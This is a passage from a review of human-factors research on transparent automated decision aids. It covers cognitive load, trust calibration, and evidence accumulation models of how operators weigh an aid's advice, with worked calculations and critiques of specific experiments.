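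The formula is useful for displays only if bits of complexity correspond to effort that people feel. Sanneman and colleagues tested this in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting samples by colour. In both, more complex explanations went with higher NASA-TLX workload scores. Participants also knew less about what the system valued when the explanation represented the reward less accurately. On a measure based on how the system should behave, understanding increased with the explanation's accuracy in the grid task but not in the colour task. The researchers note that the colour task needed more complicated pictures and warn that a good abstraction can fail if the display presents it badly.

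This approach covers only half of the cognitive-load account, because the formula adds load for everything the explanation contains but subtracts none for the calculation the user no longer has to do. Participants reported less workload with Gegoff's fullest display than with the one that showed only final scores, even though the fullest display contained more information. A formula that predicted workload from complexity would have ranked those two displays in the wrong order.

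The choice of Y, which is what the designer wants the operator to be able to predict, also matters when operators have to catch errors. If Y is the aid's score for each vehicle, a short explanation can leave out the weather symbols, because the score already includes their effect. But if Y is whether the recommendation is correct, the formula would keep the symbols, because a missing one is often the only visible sign of a mistake.

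### Do explanations wear people down?

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose that the harm builds up over time. In their theory, an explanation makes people question their own judgement because the AI considered something they missed. This self-questioning uses up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. When the load exceeds that capacity, people feel less in control of the decision and eventually stop engaging with the system. They argue that this can happen even when the explanation is correct and the person trusts the AI.

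The researchers treat the sense of control, or autonomy, as a quantity that drifts up or down with random fluctuations. The average rate of change depends on the amount of information, I:

rate = μ₀ − bI − gI²

Here μ₀ is the rate at which autonomy recovers without any explanation, and b and g set how fast information reduces it. If μ₀ is 0.02 per minute and b and g are both 0.01, autonomy holds steady on average at I = 1. At I = 2 the rate is 0.02 − 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.04, and average autonomy falls to about 67% of its starting value after ten minutes. A person disengages when autonomy falls to a threshold, which is lower for people with more working memory, so they stay engaged longer.

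Margondai and Mouloua make five predictions, including that autonomy declines exponentially when there is too much information, that people disengage sooner when there is more information, and that differences between people grow over time. They suggest testing these predictions by asking people to rate their control every 30 seconds and recording when people stop using the AI's help.

Some of the paper's predictions need more care. In the equations, disengagement is certain whenever the growth rate of average autonomy is below half the variance of the random fluctuations, so it can be certain even while average autonomy is rising. Suppose the variance in the example is 0.06 per minute. With no explanation at all, average autonomy would rise at 0.02 per minute, but everyone would eventually disengage because 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.03. To show that explanations wear people down,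 researchers would therefore need to show that people give up sooner with more information, not just that they give up. With the same numbers, the differences between people at I = 2 would grow at first and then shrink, because almost everyone's autonomy would be close to zero, whereas the paper predicts a steady increase.

The evidence for the theory is also indirect. Margondai and Mouloua support it with simulations of their own equations, which can show what the theory implies but not whether people behave that way. In the simulations, adjusting the amount of information to the user's state works better than always showing everything or always showing the minimum. But the formula for decision quality already assumes that quality rises with information and then falls, so the advantage of showing an intermediate amount comes partly from that assumption.

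The human studies they cite measured other things. In one, physicians reached 55% with explanations of how a model works overall and 81% to 87% with explanations of individual cases, which also took less effort. That fits the idea that effort matters, but it doesn't show that a declining sense of control caused the difference. The two kinds of explanation also differ in how useful they are for the case at hand.

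The vehicle experiments are hard to reconcile with the theory as it stands. The theory assumes that more information always adds load, so in its equation more information always drains autonomy faster. In Gegoff's study, workload ratings rose and then fell as information increased. Tatasciore et al. (2024), who also varied whether the aid displayed its confidence, found lower workload and faster correct decisions with more transparency, and the group's pooled analysis was consistent with this. The theory also suggests that a detailed display should become less helpful as a session goes on, but in the second self-selection experiment the benefit appeared only in the last block.

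None of these experiments measured people's sense of control, so they test only the theory's assumption about load, not its later steps. They also used quick, separate missions with breaks between blocks, which may have given participants time to recover. Margondai and Mouloua could answer the objection by redefining I as the work an explanation adds minus the work it saves, but they would then have to give up their proposal to measure it by counting the features on display or rating the level of detail. The revised theory would predict trouble mainly from long or technical explanations that don't reduce how much the user has to work out.

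## Trust calibration

The early experiments were based on the assumption that transparency changes decisions by bringing the operator's trust into line with the aid's reliability. Testing that claim requires distinguishing trust, reliance and calibration. Trust is an attitude, which *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes as the state that determines how willing a person is to rely on automation when uncertain. Reliance is an act, such as accepting Plan A. Calibration is a match between trust and the aid's actual reliability.

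Reliance on an automated aid depends on more than trust. An operator may accept advice they doubt because the 30-second limit is nearly up, or ignore an aid they trust because the mission is easy.

### Right on average, wrong on every error

Suppose the Recommender is right on eight missions out of ten, and three operators each estimate the chance that its advice is right. Each operator's estimates average 80%.

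| What the operator does | Estimated chance that the advice is right | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Missions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% every time | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 8 |
| Accepts eight recommendations at random | 80% every time | 6.4 of 8 on average | 1.6 of 2 on average | 6.8 on average |
| Judges each case | 95% for good advice, 20% for bad | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 10 |

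All three have average trust that exactly matches the aid's accuracy. They could get the same score on a questionnaire at the end of the block, even though one of them accepts every wrong recommendation. To avoid misuse, trust has to be calibrated case by case, so that it is higher when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

Researchers sometimes aim to match people's acceptance rate to the aid's reliability, but that match doesn't in itself improve decisions. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer and colleagues note that participants followed 72% of a ship-steering aid's turn advice although it was right 87.5% of the time, and they set out to close the gap. But people who accepted 87.5% of the advice at random would turn the right way only about 78% of the time, compared with 87.5% if they accepted all of it.

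If every recommendation looks 80% likely to be right, an operator's best choice is to accept them all, including the ones that turn out to be wrong. Misuse can therefore happen without overtrust.

### Transparency with a less reliable aid

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* gave 193 people a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. They saw either its final scores alone or the scores and how it calculated them. Hit rates were lower with the less reliable aid only among people who saw the scores alone, so the researchers concluded that transparency had removed the extra disuse of that aid.

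That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of a hit, which required participants to accept a correct recommendation and also judge correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Someone who accepted good advice without noticing a harmless mistake in the bars scored a miss. The less reliable aid gave inaccurate information on 35% of missions, compared with 10% for the other aid, and mistakes are harder to spot in a final score. Some of the apparent disuse may therefore have been cases where people accepted good advice without understanding it. The researchers chose the strict definition to reward informed decisions, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a change in reliance.

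Transparency did not reduce misuse. Participants rejected 65% of the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations when its working was shown and 67% when they saw only final scores. With the working shown, they rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong recommendations. The researchers suggest that people examined the details less closely when the aid had a good record, as theories based on the expected value of information predict. However, the effect of reliability on correct rejections did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.12), and each participant using the 90% reliable aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

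Participants trusted the more reliable aid more, rating it 3.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.30 for the other. Showing the aid's working raised hit rates and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, but made no difference to trust ratings.

The researchers still describe this as better trust calibration, because participants could judge each recommendation on its own information instead of on the aid's record. They may be right, but they inferred calibration from participants' decisions and did not ask how much participants trusted each recommendation. Participants would have made the same decisions if the display had only made the recommendations easier to check.

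### Showing the aid's confidence

Showing operators how confident the aid is in each recommendation is a more direct way to help them calibrate their trust case by case. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave this information to 67 of their 131 participants. Advice labelled "highly confident" was right 90% of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time. Participants learned the percentages in training, and each label appeared on half the missions.

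The fuller display raised d′ from 1.79 to 2.18 for participants without the labels and from 1.83 to 2.13 for those with them. The labels didn't increase the benefit of transparency. They made no overall difference to d′ either, but they did change how readily participants agreed:

| Label | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Missions right (derived) | Missions right if accepting everything |
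|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 | 82% | 60% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 | 88% | 90% |

Agreeing more readily when the label is higher is sensible. Signal detection theory gives the best response bias when both kinds of mistake cost the same:

best c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Here p is the chance that the advice is right, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the lower label, the best c is about −0.22, almost exactly the participants' value. For the higher label, the best c is about −1.22, and participants were much too reluctant to agree. They would have got slightly more of the higher-label missions right by accepting every recommendation.

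But agreeing that readily would have nearly doubled their misuse on those missions. With d′ at 1.80 and c at −1.22, they would have accepted about 63% of the wrong recommendations instead of 36%. An operator can use the label to decide how readily to agree, but not to identify the one highly confident recommendation in ten that is wrong. These calculations are approximate because they use group averages and each participant saw only five such errors per block.

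Confidence information is more useful when it can change whether people should follow the advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft discuss an earlier experiment in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid was right on 89% of the trials where it showed high confidence and 25% of those where it showed low confidence. Pilots who saw the confidence information followed bad advice less often. Some reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, which is a good strategy when three-quarters of it is wrong. The same strategy would work poorly with the Recommender, whose low-confidence advice is still right more often than not.

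The second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues had a similar weakness. Half of the 56 participants saw a confidence rating with each recommendation from Caskade, the collision-avoidance aid. Advice rated 65% to 69% was right 59% of the time, advice rated 70% to 74% was right 73% of the time, and advice rated 75% to 80% was always right. The ratings were valid in that higher numbers meant better advice, but they spanned only 15 points while accuracy spanned 41, and even the lowest rating implied that the advice was probably right.

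The ratings had no reliable effect on acceptance, safety or trust. Participants with ratings accepted 76% of the correct turn recommendations and 61% of the wrong ones. Those without ratings accepted 75% and 51%, respectively. These figures give a d′ of about 0.4 with ratings and 0.6 without. Each person saw only eight wrong recommendations, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

Participants may also have learned for themselves the information the ratings were meant to provide. Across both groups, they followed 81% of the advice on the easiest problems and 64% on the hardest, where Caskade made most of its mistakes. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more on hard problems, and they infer that participants learned from feedback that Caskade failed on those problems and so trusted it less there. That is plausible, but participants rated their trust only once,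 at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that trust changed with difficulty.

### Is trust the link?

The correlation between trust and acceptance across participants in that experiment was 0.59 with confidence ratings and 0.67 without them. In the first Caskade experiment, it was 0.45. Squaring these correlations shows that 35%, 45% and 20% of the variation in acceptance, respectively, is associated with variation in trust. Pharmer and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation across studies between individuals' trust in an aid and their dependence on it. Changes in an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected dependence.

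A modest correlation between trust and acceptance isn't strong evidence against a causal link, because questionnaires and small samples of decisions are noisy. If the trust measure had a reliability of 0.7 and the acceptance measure 0.8, a true correlation of 0.79 would appear as 0.59. A high correlation wouldn't establish the link either, because participants rated their trust after the task, and those who had followed the aid and scored well had a reason to report trusting it.

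Experiments that change the display are more informative. In the reliability experiment, showing the aid's working improved hit rates and left trust ratings where they were. In the experiment with confidence labels, it raised trust among participants without labels, from 2.29 to 2.58 out of 5. Among those with labels, the rise from 2.52 to 2.62 was not significant, yet d′ improved by a similar amount in both groups. (The two rises in trust did not differ significantly from each other, so this comparison adds only a little.)

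General trust in the aid, which the questionnaires measure, is therefore unlikely to be the main way transparency improves decisions. Trust in each particular recommendation could still be, but none of these experiments measured it separately from the decision. If researchers infer that trust from someone's acceptance of the advice, they can't also use it to explain the acceptance.

### How people learn an aid's reliability

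Trust also changes as people see the aid succeed and fail. *Trust Calibration in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* points out that much of the research measures trust at a single point in time, and that most studies of how it changes use systems whose reliability stays the same.

Strickland and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which an automated aid's reliability usually changed without warning. In one condition it fell from 95% to 55% and then rose again. The 240 students classified vessels on a map, saw the aid's classification, and accepted or rejected it. After learning the right answer, they estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be correct. Estimates like these measure the part of trust that concerns how often the aid is right.

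The researchers compared several accounts of how people reach these estimates. The simplest successful one is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is how far the outcome was from what the person expected. The learning rate, α, sets how much of that error the person corrects. Recent outcomes count for more than old ones because each update shrinks the influence of everything before it.

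A version with two learning rates fitted better. A person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally reports the slow one. If the two drift further apart than a threshold, the aid's reliability may have changed, and the person reports the fast one. The fitted values varied between conditions, but a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.30 are typical. With both estimates starting at 80%:

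| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate the person reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid wrong | 78% | 52% | 26 points | 78% |
| Aid wrong again | 75% | 34% | 41 points | 34% |
| Aid right | 76% | 57% | 19 points | 76% |

One error barely changes the estimate of the aid's reliability, a second in a row cuts it by more than half, and a single success then reverses most of the drop. The sharp drop is useful if the aid has broken down. If the aid's reliability is steady, two errors in a row are only bad luck, and an operator who acts on the lower estimate will start rejecting good advice.

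The two-rate model had the best overall fit in seven of the eight conditions, and one unusual participant caused the exception. But the best model varied a great deal from person to person. For 83% of participants, one model was clearly the best. The two-rate model was the best for at most 48% of them in any condition. In the condition where reliability dropped from 90% to 70% and later recovered, a model with no learning was the best for 47% of them. Some of these people may not have been trying to track the aid.

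The model explains average calibration better than case-by-case calibration. The aid's errors were unrelated to the vessels' features, so participants could learn only its overall accuracy. An operator who estimated that accuracy perfectly would still think every recommendation was 80% likely to be right.

The learning model suggests one way that transparency could reduce disuse. After the aid makes two errors in a row, an operator who can confirm from the bar graph that its next recommendation is sound does not need to rely on a lowered estimate of its reliability. That would fit the reliability experiment, where the fuller display made hit rates depend less on the aid's record. Nobody has yet fitted the learning model to an experiment that varied transparency.

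### Learning when the aid fails

Carter, Loft and Visser's (2024) Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model deals more directly with individual cases. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft draw on it to describe calibration as expertise in predicting an aid's errors, which people gain by understanding how the aid performs under different conditions. Carter and colleagues argue that meaningful communication from the automation helps people calibrate their trust, but superficial human-like features do not.

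For example, suppose the Recommender is right on 95% of missions where one environmental factor matters and 50% of those where three do. If two-thirds of missions have one factor, it is right 80% of the time overall. An operator who has learned only the overall rate expects the same performance everywhere, and so doesn't know to check the three-factor missions more carefully. A display that shows which factors the Recommender used would make it easier to discover the difference in accuracy.

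Knowing how often the advice is wrong on each type of mission still doesn't let the operator identify individual errors. On the complicated missions, this operator knows that about half the advice is wrong, but has to read the map to tell whether a particular piece of advice is.

How much other work people have could affect this learning. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (August 2026) reports evidence that cognitive load affects some of the ways people update trust from trial to trial but not others. For example, a busy operator might not notice whether the last recommendation was right, or might notice but adjust their trust less. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people may stop tracking an aid when they are busy and fall back on what they already believed. If so, they would still trust an aid that got worse during a busy period as much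 as they had before.

### Changing the display to suit the operator's trust

If trust and workload change from moment to moment, the best display might too. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system based on this idea using control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots.

Participants searched buildings for gunmen with advice from a robot that was 70% accurate. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, but meeting a gunman added a 20-second penalty. Heavy armour took 7 seconds and was always safe. The least detailed display showed the robot's finding and the armour it recommended. The next added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had sensed, and the most detailed also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

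The model treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. It estimates trust from whether the person follows the advice, and workload from how long they take. Each state can change depending on the latest recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and how much detail the display shows. Akash and colleagues fitted these probabilities to data from 196 people, then had the system choose the display expected to give the best value of:

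ζ × decision score + (1 − ζ) × speed score

Both scores are penalties in seconds, and ζ sets how much good decisions matter compared with quick ones. When ζ was 0.50, the system never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to read. When ζ was 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when it estimated that trust was very likely high, to stop people from following bad advice without checking.

In tests with new participants, always showing the thermal images led to the best decisions but slow responses. The adaptive displays fell between the least and most detailed fixed displays on both decision quality and speed. They let a designer choose a balance between the two.

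This model can't provide evidence that trust causes reliance, because Akash and colleagues built that assumption into it. In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows the advice 98% of the time and a person with low trust rejects it more than 99% of the time, so "trust" is nearly equivalent to the latest decision. The model starts with an 87% chance that trust is high. If trust doesn't change between decisions, a single rejection lowers that chance to about 13%.

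A person can reasonably reject a recommendation without having lost trust in the system. Gunmen were in half of the buildings, so when the robot recommended light armour there was still a 30% chance of meeting one. Following that advice took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour took 7. A participant who knew exactly how accurate the robot was, and had no other information, should therefore have rejected every recommendation of light armour. The model would have classified this perfectly calibrated participant as having low trust.

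### Overtrust or shortcuts?

Operators who accept wrong advice may believe that the aid is more reliable than it is. Alternatively, they may know its reliability well but use a shortcut, such as accepting Plan A whenever the green borders favour it, because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. Designers would address overtrust by giving operators more honest information about the aid's mistakes, and shortcuts by making checks easier.

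Changing the aid's reliability can't separate these explanations. A more reliable aid earns more trust, but it also gives the operator less reason to check, so both predict the extra misuse that appeared with the 90% reliable Recommender. Two other comparisons would be more informative:

- **Make checking easier.** Researchers could mark on the map which factors the aid used, and keep its reliability the same. If operators were taking shortcuts to save effort, they should catch more errors without reporting less trust. Operators who saw no need to check should change much less.
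- **Ask for an estimate.** Before each choice, operators could state the chance that this recommendation is right. Operators who overtrust an 80% reliable aid should give estimates that average well above 80%. Those taking a shortcut could give accurate estimates and accept the advice anyway. Since the question might itself prompt people to check, a second group should do the task without it.

Timing might also help distinguish changes in trust from the effects of limited working memory. Margondai and Mouloua argue that limits on working memory act immediately, while trust develops over longer periods. They use this to explain why people disengage from an AI system, but it applies equally to over-agreement. If misuse rises as soon as a deadline shortens, a change in trust is unlikely to be the cause. A sudden change in misuse after two visible errors would be harder to interpret, because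 in Strickland's model estimates of reliability can also change quickly.

There is little evidence that people generally trust these aids too much. Participants in the confidence-label experiment rejected between 9% and 15% of the good advice, and they were too sceptical of the recommendations most likely to be right. Pharmer and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people depend on reliable automation less than its reliability warrants. In the vehicle task, participants caught fewer errors when they had less time and paid for more checks when mistakes cost more, which fits the shortcut explanation better. But a short deadline can also prevent a careful operator from finishing a check.

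Operators can also check the advice and fail to find the error. In the reliability experiment, participants had to judge the aid's information on every mission, so they had a reason to examine it. Those with the fullest display still accepted between 24% and 35% of the wrong recommendations. Some may have missed the mistake and called the information accurate, and others may have noticed it but wrongly decided that it didn't change the answer. Neither failure requires overtrust or a shortcut. Sorting the wrong acceptances by what participants said about the information would separate the two.

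## How advice and evidence are combined into a choice

An operator who reads the bar graph and checks the map still has to combine what they find with the aid's recommendation. Evidence accumulation models describe how this could happen, with the person gathering evidence for each option until one option has enough to be chosen. The models predict how long a choice takes as well as which option the person picks. This helps separate explanations that d′ and c can't, because those measures use only the choices.

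### A race between two options

The linear ballistic accumulator is one of the simpler models of this kind. It treats a choice as a race between accumulators, one for each option. Each accumulator is a running total of the evidence for its option, and four quantities decide when it finishes:

- The **starting point** is the evidence an option has before the person has looked at anything. It varies randomly from one decision to the next.
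- The **rate** is how fast evidence for the option builds up. It also varies between decisions, but stays constant within each one.
- The **threshold** is the amount of evidence the person requires before choosing. A cautious person sets it high, which makes decisions slower and usually more accurate.
- The **non-decision time** covers everything else, such as taking in the screen and pressing the key.

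finishing time = (threshold − starting point) / rate + non-decision time

The person chooses whichever option finishes first. Researchers look for the values that best reproduce a person's choices and the full spread of their decision times.

*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers check that these values measure what they are supposed to measure. Asking people to be accurate instead of fast raises their thresholds. Making the options easier to tell apart raises the rate for the right one, and requiring a more elaborate response lengthens the non-decision time. However, a manipulation usually changes more than one value.

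### What advice does to the race

Suppose an air traffic controller has to decide whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other, and the correct answer is "conflict". In this made-up example, the threshold is 8, both accumulators start at 2, and the non-decision time is 0.3 seconds. Evidence builds up at 3 units per second for "conflict" and 2 units per second for "no conflict". The controller would take (8 − 2)/3 + 0.3 = 2.3 seconds to answer "conflict" and (8 − 2)/2 + 0.3 = 3.3 seconds to answer "no conflict", so the controller chooses correctly.

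Now suppose an aid's advice slows the accumulator for the other answer by 1.5 units per second, which researchers call inhibition. The table shows its effect on this problem and on an easier one, where evidence for the right answer builds up at 4 units per second.

| Problem | Advice | Right answer would finish | Wrong answer would finish | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | Right, after 2.3 s |
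| Hard | Correct | 2.3 s | 12.3 s | Right, after 2.3 s |
| Hard | Wrong | 4.3 s | 3.3 s | Wrong, after 3.3 s |
| Easy | None | 1.8 s | 3.3 s | Right, after 1.8 s |
| Easy | Correct | 1.8 s | 12.3 s | Right, after 1.8 s |
| Easy | Wrong | 2.7 s | 3.3 s | Right, after 2.7 s |

When the advice is wrong, it slows the right answer in the same way. The controller then gets the hard problem wrong, but still gets the easy one right after taking almost a second longer.

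Correct advice helps when random variation would otherwise let the wrong answer win. It seems to do nothing here because the right answer would have won without it. But if the wrong answer's rate happened to be 3.5 on one hard problem, that answer would finish after 2.0 seconds and win. Correct advice would cut the wrong answer's rate to 2, and the controller would choose correctly after 2.3 seconds.

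Advice could also speed up the answer it recommends, which researchers call excitation. Adding 1.5 to the rate for the right answer on the hard problem would shorten the decision from 2.3 to 1.6 seconds. The risk is that a controller who had taken in no evidence would still reach the threshold on the advice alone, after 6/1.5 + 0.3 = 4.3 seconds. Inhibition avoids this risk because it can't push any answer over the threshold, so the controller has to get some evidence from the aircraft.

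### The aircraft experiment

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) tested which of these things people do. Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions about pairs of simulated aircraft, with eight seconds for each pair. For half of the decisions, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. The researchers matched the problems with and without the aid on the aircraft's speeds and distances so they could compare decisions between the two conditions.

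| | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid | Time for a correct answer without the aid | Time for a correct answer with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems where the aid was right | 89% | 94% | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Problems where the aid was wrong | 89% | 73% | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

With two possible answers, the 94% is a hit rate and the 73% is a correct rejection rate. Weighting them by the aid's reliability gives an overall accuracy of about 92%, slightly better than the people (89%) or the aid (90%) alone.

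The pattern looks like inhibition, because correct advice improved accuracy without making people faster, and wrong advice slowed even their correct answers. The fitted model showed both effects of advice, but inhibition was much larger. In simulations, inhibition produced most of the benefit of correct advice and most of the harm from wrong advice. People's thresholds were nearly the same with and without the aid.

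A reviewer of the paper suggested another possibility, that people read the advice first and so gave the recommended answer a head start. In the model, this is equivalent to a lower threshold for that answer. Strickland and colleagues fitted a version of the model that allowed a lower threshold and found no support for it.

The researchers suggest that people used inhibition because it let them benefit from the advice without letting it decide for them. The payment scheme encouraged this, since accepting wrong advice cost nine times as much as rejecting correct advice. Participants didn't know the exact figure, but the instructions described the penalty as substantially greater. The researchers accept that people might use advice differently if accepting wrong advice cost less.

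Inhibition also didn't protect people from misusing advice. The participants whose accuracy improved most with correct advice tended to lose the most accuracy when the advice was wrong (r = 0.79). Inhibition was associated with the improvements and excitation with the losses, but the worked example shows why someone who relies on inhibition would still make errors.

### When the aid is better than the person

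Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, compared how people used aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of aircraft task. The more reliable aid had larger effects on choices and decision times, and people trusted it more. As in the earlier experiment, when people got the answer right despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched problems without an aid.

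In the model, people treated the 75% aid mainly as an advisor but accumulated evidence directly from the 95% aid's advice, a process called excitation. The 2026 tutorial summarises the two experiments as showing that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better.

This direct input varied in size between people and was larger in those who trusted the aid more. *Automated decision aids* proposes that one way trust affects decisions is by changing this input, which is more specific than a general link between trust and acceptance. But the evidence is a correlation, and the trust may have resulted from relying on the advice. In the earlier experiment with the 90% aid, trust was not significantly related to how much the advice helped or hurt, although 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

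Someone who is less accurate than a 95% reliable aid can reasonably let it take over some of the decision, and people may even rely on such aids too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) had 127 participants do a signal detection task with and without an aid. Their aided performance was consistently worse than that of an optimal strategy, and the paper's main conclusion is that operators use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

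### Doing a second task without help

Operators often have other tasks that no aid helps with. Russell Boag, Luke Strickland and colleagues extended the model to cover this case. In their experiment, people judged pairs of aircraft with or without advice, and in some blocks they also had to remember to press a different key whenever an aircraft had one of several call signs. The extended model has a third accumulator for the call-sign response. Noticing a call sign also slows the accumulators for the aircraft judgement, which gives the call-sign response time to finish first.

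The model simply adds these influences together:

rate for an answer to the aircraft judgement = evidence from the aircraft + excitation if the advice agrees, or − inhibition if it disagrees − slowing from a call sign, if there is one

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the aircraft supply evidence for "conflict" at 3 units per second and that advice that agrees adds 0.5. With the same thresholds as before, the controller would answer "conflict" after about 2.0 seconds. If a call sign takes away 1, the answer takes 2.7 seconds, which gives the call-sign response 0.7 seconds more to finish first. Strong excitation would use up that extra time, so a busy person has a reason to avoid strong excitation.

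A 2025 MathPsych conference abstract, which appears to describe the same work, reports that people adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition to protect the second task. It also reports two drawbacks. The aid slowed the accumulation of evidence for the unaided task, and people lowered their thresholds for both tasks when they had advice, which the researchers interpret as greater reliance on the aid. An evaluation of the aided task alone would miss the slower accumulation.

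The 2026 tutorial fits a simplified version of the model to the same experiment, and its results for excitation are much weaker. It uses Bayes factors, which measure how well the data support an effect relative to no effect, so a value of 1 favours neither.

| Effect of advice | Aircraft judgements only | With the call-sign task |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | 1.0 | 547 |
| Excitation | 0.43 | 0.24 |

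The evidence for inhibition is clear when people had the second task but evenly balanced when they didn't, although another test in the tutorial did favour inhibition there. Both values for excitation lean towards no effect. The difference in excitation between the two situations had a Bayes factor of 14.9, so Strickland and colleagues conclude that people sensibly adapt by using less excitation when they are busy. That conclusion depends on comparing two effects when the analysis clearly detected neither. The estimate of excitation with the call-sign task was also slightly negative, which makes no sense in the theory. The original model fitted the data more closely, so its evidence may be stronger.

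### Translating transparency into the model

None of these experiments varied how much of the aid's reasoning people saw. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (2023) reviews applications of accumulation models to air traffic control, driving and maritime surveillance, but no one appears to have published a fit to an experiment on transparency. The following is therefore a hypothesis about which of the model's values a more detailed display could change.

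The display could give people **better evidence**, which raises the rate for the right option whether or not the aid recommends it. It could make them **more cautious**, which raises the thresholds for both options. It could give the recommended option a **head start**, for example if people see the green borders first and start out leaning towards Plan A. Or it could **strengthen inhibition**, if a recommendation with reasons suppresses the alternative more than one without them.

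A simplified race shows what each change would do. Suppose that only the rates vary randomly between decisions, with a standard deviation of 1. If both options start from the same point and have the same threshold, the one with the higher rate wins, so:

chance of choosing correctly = Φ[(average rate for the right option − average rate for the wrong option) / √2]

Φ is the inverse of z, so it converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Suppose that with the less detailed display, the evidence alone gives average rates of 3.20 for the right option and 2.00 for the wrong one, and advice slows the option it goes against by 0.46. When the advice is right, it slows the wrong option to 1.54, so the difference is 3.20 − 1.54 = 1.66 and the hit rate is 88%. When the advice is wrong, it slows the right option to 2.74, so the difference is 2.74 − 2.00 = 0.74 and the correct rejection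 rate is 70%.

Every change in the table except caution is just large enough to raise the hit rate to 94%. The percentages are illustrative and weren't fitted to data.

| What the detailed display changes | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Time for correct acceptances | Time for correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 70% | – | – |
| Better evidence (right option's rate up by 0.54) | 94% | 82% | Shorter | Shorter |
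| More caution | Higher | Usually higher | Longer | Longer |
| Head start for the recommended option | 94% | 55% | Shorter | Slightly shorter |
| Stronger inhibition (up by 0.54) | 94% | 56% | About the same | Longer |
| Better evidence and stronger inhibition (0.27 each) | 94% | 70% | Shorter | The same |

Caution has no percentages because it helps only by reducing the influence of random starting points, which the simplified race leaves out. The head start makes correct rejections slightly faster because the recommended option finishes sooner, so only the quicker rejections finish before it. This prediction is specific to a race between separate accumulators. Stronger excitation would produce almost the same pattern as a head start.

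Choices alone would barely distinguish a head start from stronger inhibition, because both would increase the tendency to agree without changing d′. Decision times separate them, because a head start makes acceptances faster and stronger inhibition makes correct rejections slower.

### Which changes fit the experiments

In the pooled Recommender experiments, the detailed display raised hit rates, left correct rejections about the same, and made correct decisions faster. No single change in the table predicts all three results. Better evidence should also have produced more correct rejections, more caution should have slowed people down, and a head start or stronger inhibition should have increased misuse.

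The last row fits only because its two changes are equal. Correct rejections would rise if better evidence had the larger effect, and fall if inhibition did. It would be a coincidence for the two effects to cancel out in several experiments, although those experiments measured correct rejections too imprecisely to show that they cancelled exactly.

The bar graph may instead improve the evidence only when the aid is right, since an operator who finds a mistake in the graph has to redo part of the calculation. This account avoids the coincidence. Raising the right option's rate by 0.54 only when the advice is correct gives the same hit rate of 94% and correct rejection rate of 70%. It also predicts faster acceptances and no change in the speed of correct rejections, so it would be hard to tell apart from the last row. The main difference is that acceptances should speed up more.

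In Mercado's results, adding the agent's reasoning raised hits and correct rejections by similar amounts, as better evidence should. Better evidence should also speed up decisions, but they got no faster. Perhaps people also became more cautious, or perhaps reading the extra information took up the time that better evidence saved.

An experiment on medical advice shows that information about an aid can change caution alone. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* compared advice attributed to an algorithm with advice attributed to a person. People took longer over the algorithm's advice. In the model, higher thresholds explained the delay, and rates and prior preferences did not differ. The result was the same whether the human advice was attributed to lay people or to expert radiologists. The experiment varied the source of the advice, not the reasoning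 behind it, but it shows how to use a model to trace a change in decision time to a single cause.

### Why the vehicle task is hard to model

Fitting a model to the Recommender experiments would be difficult with the existing data. A block of the vehicle task has only about ten wrong recommendations, whereas each participant in the aircraft experiment saw 120. Responses to wrong recommendations are the most important data for fitting the model, because a head start and stronger inhibition imply different response times when people reject bad advice.

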